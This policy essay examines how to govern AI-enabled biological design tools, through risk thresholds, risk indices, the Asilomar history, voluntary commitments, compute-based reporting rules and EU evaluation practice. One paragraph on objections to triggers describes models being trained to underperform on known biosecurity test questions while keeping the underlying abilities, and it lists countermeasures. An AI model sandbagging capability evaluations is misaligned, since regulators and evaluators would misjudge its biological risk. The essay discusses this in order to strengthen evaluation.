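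It chose this approach to avoid restricting research on the basis of predictions. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) defends the choice, arguing that beneficial work can continue while agencies watch concrete indicators. This is an advantage over a blanket restriction, but the indicators are less concrete than the paper suggests because they depend on words such as "robust", "clear" and "predictably".

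The AI-written bacteriophages are a good test of the recommendation. They were new viruses and could copy themselves, but experts could disagree about whether the result was predictable, because so few of the designs worked. A laboratory that made enough designs could count on getting some viruses, though any single design would probably fail. The recommendation doesn't assign anyone to decide. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) calls for more than assessment, treating AI's ability to produce novel viruses as a reason to build layered defences before the danger becomes undeniable.

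At the 2025 Paris workshop, RAND asked participants to fill in questionnaires and then discuss thresholds and mitigations. The participants strongly supported "modular" if-then frameworks that tie concrete triggers to predefined responses. A modular design should let an agency revise one trigger without reopening the others.

AI companies had meanwhile written their own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* discusses them as part of the companies' safety frameworks, which explain how developers will manage severe risks. *AI and biological risk* (2025) found the most thorough published evaluations in the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI release with their models. Those evaluations cover general-purpose models, and a university group that publishes a protein-design tool usually has no safety framework.

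RAND's December 2026 framework, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), argues that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances in these tools, and that current governance can't respond to a new hazardous capability in anything near real time. The framework sets risk thresholds for several specific capabilities and matches the capabilities to policy responses, including preparations that policymakers can make before a tool becomes more capable. It is addressed to public and private decision makers and covers both accidents and misuse.

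| Version | Covers | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies, 2025 | Biological AI tools | New datasets or model abilities | Monitoring, then risk assessment and unspecified mitigation |
| AI companies' frameworks | General-purpose models | Test results at a set level of capability | The company's own safeguards |
| Panjabi, October 2026 | AI in general | Signs that AI is lowering barriers in the laboratory | Outside testing, tracing, wider screening |
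| RAND, December 2026 | Biological AI tools | Specific hazardous capabilities with risk thresholds | Matching policy responses, including preparation |

RAND made the main advance since 2025 by connecting capabilities to policies, whereas the National Academies mostly connected them to further study. An agency would still have to adopt RAND's framework and name the official who declares that a tool has crossed a threshold.

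Panjabi's own proposals show how easily a response can slip out of the formula. He is watching for three things:

- someone without advanced training using AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert
- an AI-generated sequence of concern in an order to a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory
- proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires

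He pairs them with independent testing before release, watermarks and tracing, and wider screening. These measures are sensible, but the first two mostly help someone notice the trigger. Without a way to trace AI designs, for example, a supplier may never learn that an ordered sequence came from AI. Tracing therefore has to be in place beforehand, and officials still need to decide what they would do when such an order arrives.

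### Scoring risks

A threshold applies to one capability at a time. An agency with hundreds of tools or documents to review also needs a way to decide which to examine first, such as a scoring system.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, helps institutions decide whether to release information that someone could misuse. A reviewer rates the information on two five-level axes, which form a grid of 25 cells. The cells fall into four risk categories, each with its own recommendations. The framework works like an if-then threshold for a document, because the score leads directly to an action.

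The grid makes decisions more consistent, but people still choose the levels. If two reviewers agree on each axis 70% of the time, and agreement on one axis is independent of agreement on the other, they will choose the same cell only 49% of the time. This is less serious because there are only four categories, so neighbouring cells often lead to the same advice. Near a boundary, though, a difference of one point can change the decision. An institution could have two people score separately and discuss any case where their categories differ.

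RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 biological AI tools for their Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains how the team chose the tools. A literature search found 890, experts suggested 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131 in eight categories such as protein engineering and vaccine design. The team shortlisted 367 with potentially advanced capabilities, then selected 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses. It rated each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

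Thirteen tools (23%) were in the highest category, "Recommended action", 15 (26%) were in "Consider action", and 29 (51%) needed no immediate action. The team had picked out these tools as advanced, so the 23% does not mean that almost a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous.

The index relies on expert judgement at several points. Experts supplied about one in six of the tools, and people decided which ones made the shortlist. Anyone can check whether a tool is available for download, but how much it would help someone cause harm is largely a matter of opinion. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. There is good reason for this, since a public list of the most dangerous tools could be an information hazard, but it means outsiders can't rescore the tools to check the results.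 A second panel could rescore them in private and publish only how often it agreed with the first.

The index also does not specify who should act. Developers in 24 countries built the 57 tools, so no single agency has authority over them all. Zakaria urges deeper testing of priority tools, so the index is useful for deciding which tools to examine but is a weak basis for restricting any of them.

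A fixed list also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned replacement that RAND will update continuously. A language model will screen new tools first, and experts will review the results. RAND will publish summaries and share the details with trusted government users.

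### Objections to triggers

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows how to measure the capabilities that matter. Participants at the Washington roundtable pointed to patchy data, results that vary between settings, and tacit knowledge. In a background paper, Hamza Chaudhry asked when AI assistance becomes significant and offered one possible answer, also as a question. Even a reliable test score would still have to be converted into an estimate of risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with a simple six-parameter model that draws on past cases, expert opinion and forecasting. But if a risk estimate is the product of six quantities and each could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 64.

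One response is to tie the threshold to the test result and estimate the risk in the assessment that follows. Another is to decide in advance what happens when the result is unclear. Anthropic concluded that one of its 2026 models had reached its threshold for help with known biological or chemical weapons but not its threshold for novel ones, and it introduced protections against both. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* infers that companies make many real decisions in cases like this and proposes warning levels between the main thresholds, based on how far AI has reduced particular bottlenecks. This seems right, provided that the early levels trigger responses that take little effort and can be reversed, because researchers will tolerate an extra review after a false alarm more readily than the loss of a tool.

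A second problem is that users can combine tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that plan, use outside software and carry out complex workflows on their own. A biological tool that falls below every threshold may become more dangerous when an agent can operate it for a user who couldn't. Zakaria likewise warns that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries between kinds of tool. Evaluators can test what a person achieves with all the available agents and tools, and repeat the test when a much better agent appears. They can't try every combination, so they will have to start with the most capable agents and the highest-rated tools. It is also harder to say who must act when three developers each supplied a part, so the response should name an owner for the combined system, such as the company that hosts the agent.

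Developers who want to stay below a threshold may also train a model to do badly on the known test questions while its related abilities remain. This could even happen by accident, if a developer filters out training data that resembles the test. Evaluators can keep their questions private, replace them regularly and insist on a version of the model without safeguards. Independent evaluators, which Panjabi recommends for other reasons, would also have less to gain from a low score than the developer does. The planned observatory will include a calculator that developers use to rate their own tools, but RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. Openly released tools have the advantage that any qualified laboratory can retest them.

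The hardest objection to answer is that politicians can ignore a trigger. Bill Gates said in 2026 that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for the ability to support a biological attack. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line and writes that "nothing followed", because nobody had decided beforehand what should. According to Owens, Steph Guerra of RAND thought in August that AI had not yet crossed the most dangerous thresholds. Without an agreed definition, both views can be right, and a politician can choose the more convenient one. President Trump and AI company leaders signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Superintelligence, in October 2026, but Panjabi complains that it largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

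Experts can't force a government to keep its commitments, but they can make inaction harder to hide. A funder could write the response into its grant conditions, so that it takes effect automatically unless a named official suspends it and publishes her reasons. Triggers also help politicians who dislike regulation, because a rule that requires action above a threshold gives them a defensible reason not to act below it. In 2023 the agreed trigger gave Panjabi grounds for not alarming the president, but he had helped to set it and was still in his job when the call came.

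## Rules that scientists adopt themselves

Scientists can limit their own work without waiting for a government to act. They decide which experiments to run, where to buy DNA and whether to publish a model's weights, so workshop participants can address guidelines to them directly. This approach makes most sense when the people who would have to change attend the workshop and officials are not yet ready to write a rule. Such guidelines do little about people who intend harm, though they may affect which tools those people can download.

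Researchers follow such guidelines partly because they agree with them and partly because they care what colleagues think. Some also hope that restraint now will prevent a stricter law later. These motives weaken once a rival can get ahead by ignoring the rule, so it helps if somebody can penalize violations. A journal can reject a paper, and a funder can stop a grant. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) recommends that grant agreements include the funder's biosecurity requirements, the consequences of non-compliance, and a duty to report accidents and near misses. It also suggests reserving part of each grant for safety, which would make compliance cheaper for the laboratory.

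### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, and Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg in alarm. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and nobody knew whether it caused cancer in people. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

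Other laboratories soon made such experiments much easier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, copied recombinant DNA in bacteria by using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria reproduce as they grow. Boyer described the work at a conference that June, and its two chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for an expert panel, which Berg led.

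In July 1974 the panel published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and another leading journal. The letter asked scientists to stop giving bacteria kinds of antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have, and to stop joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. It asked only for caution with DNA from animals themselves, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Cohen and Boyer also signed it. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the pause as voluntary and widely accepted. Scientists were probably more willing to accept it because it covered few experiments and because the letter called for a meeting to reconsider it, which took place only seven months later.

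### Matching containment to risk

According to ISAAA AfriCenter, about 150 scientists attended that meeting, most of them molecular biologists. They met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues concluded that most of the work could go ahead if scientists planned containment as part of each experiment and matched its strength to the estimated risk. The organisers admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted the strictest precautions at the beginning, with changes as knowledge improved.

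| Containment | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism noticeably more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Experiments that could create a significantly harmful organism | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
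| High | Experiments that could do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The statement then assigned types of experiment to these levels. Random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals needed moderate containment, because they might include hidden viruses able to infect people. DNA from cold-blooded animals usually needed only low containment. A few experiments had to wait, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. This list was more useful than a general promise to be careful, because biologists could look up which level of containment their experiments needed.

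Participants relied most on biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive or spread outside the laboratory. Special rooms and careful technique added protection. Anyone who relied on a weakened organism had to test it rigorously first.

### Why official rules came quickly

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the American research and helped pay for the conference. NIH's advisory committee met in San Francisco immediately afterwards and recommended the Asilomar proposals as interim guidelines. On 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the conference, NIH (1976) released its own guidelines, which applied from that day to its laboratories, grantees and contractors.

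Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the guidelines were not law, but that an agency could enforce them on anyone who took federal money. They did not bind privately funded research, although Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that companies complied voluntarily.

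The guidelines also gave scientists the permission they wanted to resume their work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the guidelines before the environmental impact statement was complete because he thought it urgent to let research proceed.

Even with a funder behind them, the guidelines depended on scientists' honesty. In early 1977 a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF cloned rat insulin DNA with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. Yi reports that the scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones and eventually destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer of Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the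 young researchers racing to clone insulin.

Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, legally avoided the strictest requirements. These applied to natural DNA from higher organisms, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial insulin gene. This was arguably a success for the guidelines, because an artificial gene could not bring a hidden virus with it.

### The missing public and the missing weapons

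David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons. He called biological weapons a very serious issue but said the meeting was not designed to deal with it. The working group on plasmids had proposed an international treaty against altering microorganisms for military purposes. In the last session, some participants tried to add a statement that certain experiments were too dangerous to do under any circumstances. Berg offered a compromise, which said that a class of experiments should not be done with "the type of containment available today", and nearly everyone accepted it.

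Cobb argues that the Asilomar conference suffered from the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons and played a significant role in President Nixon's decision to end the American programme. Meselson could have explained to the plasmid group in a few minutes that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force a month after the conference, already covered the development of new weapons. Shortly after Asilomar, Baltimore remarked at another meeting that a treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea, and an official from the US arms control agency telephoned to tell him what the convention covered.

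The public was also missing from the conference. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but decided against it. Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, an activist group that sent a document to the conference. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said most participants "just read and threw away" the document. GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's later complaint that the conference had dealt with "the means, not the ends".

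NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) describes an "extensive scientific and public airing of the issues" before the guidelines came out. NIH held a public hearing, where critics asked for more public representation and raised the problem of privately funded research. But Yi finds that the final guidelines broadly followed what scientific experts had recommended.

Imperiale and Casadevall defend the process as a remarkable success. Biologists agreed to forgo certain experiments while the risks were uncertain, NIH loosened the rules as the worst fears proved exaggerated, and the research led to human insulin and new vaccines. The narrow agenda can also be defended, because the participants had three and a half days and knew a lot about laboratories but had no authority over armies. The Soviet Union had already started a secret weapons programme using recombinant DNA, and a sentence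 in a scientists' statement is very unlikely to have stopped it.

The complaint that the public had no say in the rules is harder to answer, because an escaped organism could have infected them. A workshop on biological AI can reasonably keep its agenda narrow, but its report should list the questions it left out and suggest who should address them.

### The protein designers' commitments

Biologists who design proteins with AI wrote rules for themselves in 2024. The process began on 25 October 2023 at a summit in Seattle hosted by the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. The institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* lists academics, companies, philanthropists and government representatives among the participants, including people from the White House science office. The summit produced a plan to write voluntary guidelines.

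*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), which scientists published on 8 March 2024, contains ten promises for signatories. Three begin "We will support", which gives signatories a lot of freedom in deciding what to do. Others are more specific, such as the promises to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and to assess software for serious risks before release. Signatories may carry out each promise in whatever way is "appropriate for them".

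Most signatories signed within two weeks of the launch. In *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develop protein-design software, reports 154 signatories from 28 countries after one week. MR Online counted 158 on 21 March 2024, about 85% of the 186 listed by 24 April 2025. *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*, by Cherian and Hebbeler, gives a figure of more than 250, but this includes people on a separate list of supporters, such as biosecurity experts and executives of DNA suppliers.

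The signatories include David Baker, who runs the institute, and George Church. They signed as individuals, and UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* notes that a signature does not imply an institution's endorsement. GeekWire reported that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories. Two had signed by April 2025, but they can't commit the company.

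The statement sets up no audit, no duty to report progress and no penalty, so there is little evidence about compliance.

| Promise | What would demonstrate it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Buy DNA only from suppliers that screen | Purchase records | Unknown |
| Assess software, and limit release if serious risks remain | A published assessment for each tool | Some developers describe their assessments |
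| Help to improve DNA screening | Joint research with suppliers | At least one large study |
| Review risks at regular, secure meetings | Dates and attendance | A workshop in January 2025 |
| Report concerning research | The number of reports | Unknown |

Research on DNA screening is the clearest example of signatories keeping a promise. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, two signatories at Microsoft, worked with experts on DNA supply and screening to write *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which examines how screening can cope with proteins that AI has redesigned. The promise about buying DNA may have changed little, because many large suppliers already screen their orders.

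The closest thing to a public record of assessments before release is the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, which collects what the makers of biological AI tools have published about their precautions. It was last updated in July 2025. According to its entry for AlphaFold 3, the developers consulted experts, tested for dual-use risk and held community consultations. This doesn't show that the commitments led to those precautions, since Google had its own AI principles. Outsiders also can't check whether signatories made any of the 13 tools in the Global Risk Index's highest category, because the tools' names aren't public.

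### The Responsible Biodesign Workshop

Rosetta Commons appointed a policy researcher, Samuel Curtis, as its biosecurity fellow in May 2024. He ran surveys and discussions at the network's conferences, asking scientists, for example, what would make a modelling tool "risky". Rosetta Commons members included some of the answers in a comment to US officials who had asked about the safety of chemical and biological models (Rosetta Commons, 2025). The comment fits another of the commitments, to communicate benefits and risks. The statement suggests responding to regulators as one way to do this.

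Curtis's fellowship ended with the Responsible Biodesign Workshop, held in Washington on 10 January 2025 to put the commitments into practice. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine development, co-organised it. According to Rosetta Commons (2025), about 40 people attended in person and about 80 others took part, presumably online. Scientists introduced policy staff to protein design the evening before, which left the workshop free for four sessions on biosecurity, pandemic preparedness, the step from digital design to physical material, and the commitments. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) links to recordings of the introduction.

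Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, published the recommended actions that June, in three groups:

- make DNA screening work against AI-designed sequences
- assess the benefits and risks of particular design capabilities
- create forums where scientists and policy staff keep meeting

The 2025 list is addressed to scientists, policy staff and funders. The wider audience makes sense because protein designers can't carry out much of the list alone. For instance, they can test a screening tool, but a supplier has to install it. Unlike the 2024 commitments, under which scientists agreed to change their own conduct, much of the 2025 list depends on people who haven't signed any commitment.

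### Back to Asilomar in 2025

Six weeks later, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The historian Luis Campos of Rice University and the bioengineer Drew Endy of Stanford organised the meeting with support from the Science History Institute, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the “Spirit of Asilomar”* reports that the guests this time included artists and civil society groups. Even so, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement that challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and argued that scientists must not regulate themselves.

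AI's use in biotechnology was one of the main themes. Participants wrote statements called "entreaties", and Rice University archived 27 of them, according to its *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Some address risks where AI and biotechnology meet, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*.

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that an entreaty needed at least 30 participants as named authors or endorsers. That is about a tenth of those present, so an official shouldn't cite an entreaty on AI as the view of the whole meeting. Participants in 1975 voted on a single statement, which NIH's committee was ready to use within days. The entreaties instead went into an archive as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public.

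### Is Asilomar a model for biological AI?

At the NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, Russ Altman argued that biology had reached a new Asilomar moment. He recommended combining imperfect safeguards, such as ethics reviews, automated red-teaming and filters. The comparison works well here because the 1975 Asilomar statement also combined several barriers and required scientists to test the weakened organisms they relied on. Matching precautions to estimated risk also remains a good principle, and RAND's risk-threshold framework applies a similar one to biological AI tools.

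Copying the pause today would be much harder, partly because so many more people are involved. In 1974 only a small community could do the experiments, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of a key enzyme. Now Rosetta Commons (2025) alone brings together hundreds of developers and scientists from more than 100 laboratories, and one count of AI-enabled biological tools reached 1,107. Even if each of the 186 signatories had built a different one, people who hadn't signed would have built more than 80% of the tools. Many of those tools are harmless, but no single funder has power over the makers of the rest. A group of large funders with the same grant conditions could come closest to the influence NIH had in 1976, but it couldn't impose those conditions on companies that rely on private investment.

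Commercial interests already existed in 1975, but few participants knew about them. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men signed the letter calling for a pause. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would disrupt the discussion of safety. The 1975 statement could still say that the technique had no practical application yet, but several signatories of the 2024 commitments already work for companies whose business is protein design. A convenor now has to ask participants about patents and employers at the start, and should expect a pause to cost some of them money.

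A deeper difference is that NIH could tighten or loosen its guidelines and expect its grantees to follow the new version, but a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. This is a strong argument for the approach taken at Asilomar in 1975, which was to start strict because the risks were unknown and relax later. The protein designers chose nearly the opposite in their 2024 statement. Decisions about release start from openness, and developers limit access only when they have identified a meaningful risk that they can't resolve, so not knowing the risks tends to favor publication.

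The protein designers have a reasonable defence, because the fears of 1975 turned out to be exaggerated and a protein design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Their default of publishing unless they have identified a danger seems right for most tools, but it is risky for the few most capable ones, because a developer who hasn't looked hard for dangers won't have identified any. Developers could keep the weights of those tools private until an outside group has tested the model, and publish them if the results are reassuring.

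Scientists who keep to a pause also need to be able to check that others are doing the same, or they will suspect cheating. Recombinant DNA experiments needed laboratories, materials and staff, yet the UCSF breach came to light only through rumour. Training a model leaves fewer traces. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, which would have revealed only the largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Laboratory work is easier to observe because it usually involves a DNA order, a safety committee and several colleagues. Scientists who want to repeat the pause of 1974 would therefore do better to suspend a particular type of experiment, such as building AI-designed viruses that could infect people, than to stop training a type of model.

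## Turning recommendations into official rules

The main reason to ask for an official rule is that voluntary commitments don't bind people who refuse to sign them. Once officials accept the experts' finding, somebody still has to decide which models or experiments the rule covers, find a legal power that applies to them, and get several agencies to agree on the text, preferably before the next election. American and European officials have been trying to do this since 2023, and most of their trouble came after they had agreed that the risk was worth acting on.

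### A boundary that a lawyer can apply

A developer's lawyer has to be able to tell whether a rule applies to a particular model. A rule covering "models that could help someone build a biological weapon" is too vague for that, because experts could disagree about almost any capable model.

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, works in many contexts, and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The model also had to be good, or easy to make good, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. This definition describes a chatbot but hardly fits a biological AI tool, which learns from narrow data and usually has far fewer parameters.

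The order therefore included a numerical test that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. Companies had to report to the government if they used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ if they trained it on "primarily biological sequence data". The reports covered cybersecurity, tests for dangerous capabilities and other precautions.

Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the executive order's computing threshold arbitrary but explains the difficulty of defining which models to regulate. A broad definition could burden small organisations that build harmless models, and a narrow one could miss dangerous models. A computing threshold avoids this difficulty because developers can estimate the computing power they will use from the hardware and training time before they start. Biological models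 needed a lower threshold because they are much smaller than chatbots, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed them all.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compared nearly a hundred models with the biological threshold. xTrimoPGLM-100B had used about six times the threshold, and more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap developed xTrimoPGLM-100B, so an American order could hardly apply to them. In 2024 the largest version of ESM3, the model that designed the new fluorescent protein, also passed the threshold, with about 10²⁴ operations.

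Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, attribute that figure to the smallest version of ESM3, but this must be a mistake. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, that makes

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹

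which is about a fifteenth of the threshold. The difference matters because anyone can download the smallest version, while the larger ones stay on the company's servers behind a safety filter. The threshold caught the version that the developer still controlled and missed the one that nobody can recall.

Computing power is a poor measure of biological risk for other reasons too. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models, concludes that progress depends more on data than on computing power, which may matter even less for misuse. Epoch AI found that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much computing power as the leading specialised tools. A developer could therefore build a specialised tool for one worrying task and stay well below the threshold. About a fifth of the surveyed models were adapted from existing ones, which usually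 takes far less computing power than building a new model.

The word "primarily" left another gap. A general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. Epoch AI points out that its developer could include all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in public databases without making biology the majority of the data. At about 300 amino acids each, the sequences would make up around a fifth of it. The developer would not have had to report the model, because its training data was not primarily biological and its training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

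In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to carry out the order. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, gives a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and no separate figure for biology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties for AI models on "general-purpose" models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 falls outside this definition because it generates proteins. Yet the Act's criteria for systemic risk mention biological sequences, so legislators apparently had biological models in mind. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice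 can settle whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend combining a measure of computing power with a test of what the model can do. This would track the risk more closely, but it requires someone to run the test. The EU Act automatically assigns systemic risk to general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission may also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. Officials can then apply the threshold to easy cases and use their judgement on the rest. This power is of little use for protein models, however, while the guidelines exclude them from the general-purpose category.

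### Power over money, not over models

A clear definition has little effect if the officials who wrote it have no power over the people it applies to. The US government gets much of its power over biology from research grants, and the latest policy on dangerous experiments shows how far that power extends.

The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. The ban covers those that have a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a virus that spreads more easily or resists treatment, and could seriously harm society. An independent board must review any project that might meet this definition before an agency can fund it.

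Researchers must state in writing whether their project meets the definition, and their institution certifies the application. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project does not meet it. After a violation, an institution can lose its current grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years. Agencies will also state in every award that compliance is "material" to payment. Because this is a term from the False Claims Act, a false statement could lead to a fraud case.

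The policy treats computer design and laboratory work differently. It applies if a university group asks for federal money to build a modified virus it designed with AI, but it does not prohibit work limited to training the model and producing designs, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. A privately financed company could build the virus without violating the policy, though the government "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that refusing may affect their eligibility for funding later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

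Model developers therefore have almost no duties under the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the November 2026 policy on DNA screening also places duties on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on developers, and that Congress has passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reports that under a June 2026 executive order, developers of the most advanced models can choose whether to give the government 30 days to review a model before release.

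There is a good argument for exempting computational work, since a ban would stop much vaccine and drug research to prevent a few dangerous projects. The exemption's weakness is that people who receive no American funding can download a published model and build what it designs.

The exemption is also partly a choice, because officials already have some power over developers. According to Epoch AI, universities build the vast majority of publicly documented biological models. American universities depend heavily on federal grants, so an agency could require grantees to complete a risk assessment before publishing a model's weights. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had a documented risk assessment, so the requirement would probably change behaviour. It would work less well for the most prominent models, since companies build more of those.

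For now, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this with a funding ban, which the administration could have chosen. The policy does not specify what finding would lead the group to propose a rule.

### When companies choose their own tests

Unlike American officials, the EU has the legal power to impose safeguards, at least on general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce biological risks. Legislators left the details to a Code of Practice written by experts.

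The Commission appointed independent experts to chair working groups, and companies, academics and civil society organisations commented on the drafts. The chairs of the safety chapter said in a statement, republished by the Future of Life Institute, that they had backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking. They finished in nine months, compared with the sixteen months between the Asilomar conference and NIH's guidelines, although the Act had already settled the basic duties.

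Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess and mitigate risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, but it chooses how to test for them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that a company that doesn't sign can demonstrate compliance by other means. This freedom probably made the code easier to accept, and it lets companies adopt better tests without waiting for legislators.

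However, it also makes the results hard to compare. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reported that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, 18% with last year's model and 20% with a new one. A company that uses the internet as its baseline would report that the new model doubles the success rate, while one that uses last year's model would report an increase of about a tenth. Both would be right, but an official who saw only the headline figures could badly misjudge which model needed attention.

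GovAI found two other weaknesses. Companies mostly evaluate the version the general public will use and pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, although these can change the biological risk considerably. Regulators also see little of how companies respond to worrying results, before or after release. GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that companies should report on safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have strong filters on one platform and weaker ones on another.

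The EU's AI Office has also commissioned its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological evaluations for the Office as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. If the Office gives every model the same test under the same conditions, it can compare the results directly. GovAI is also in the consortium, so it has some interest in more testing. But anyone can check GovAI's complaint about baselines by reading reports from two companies.

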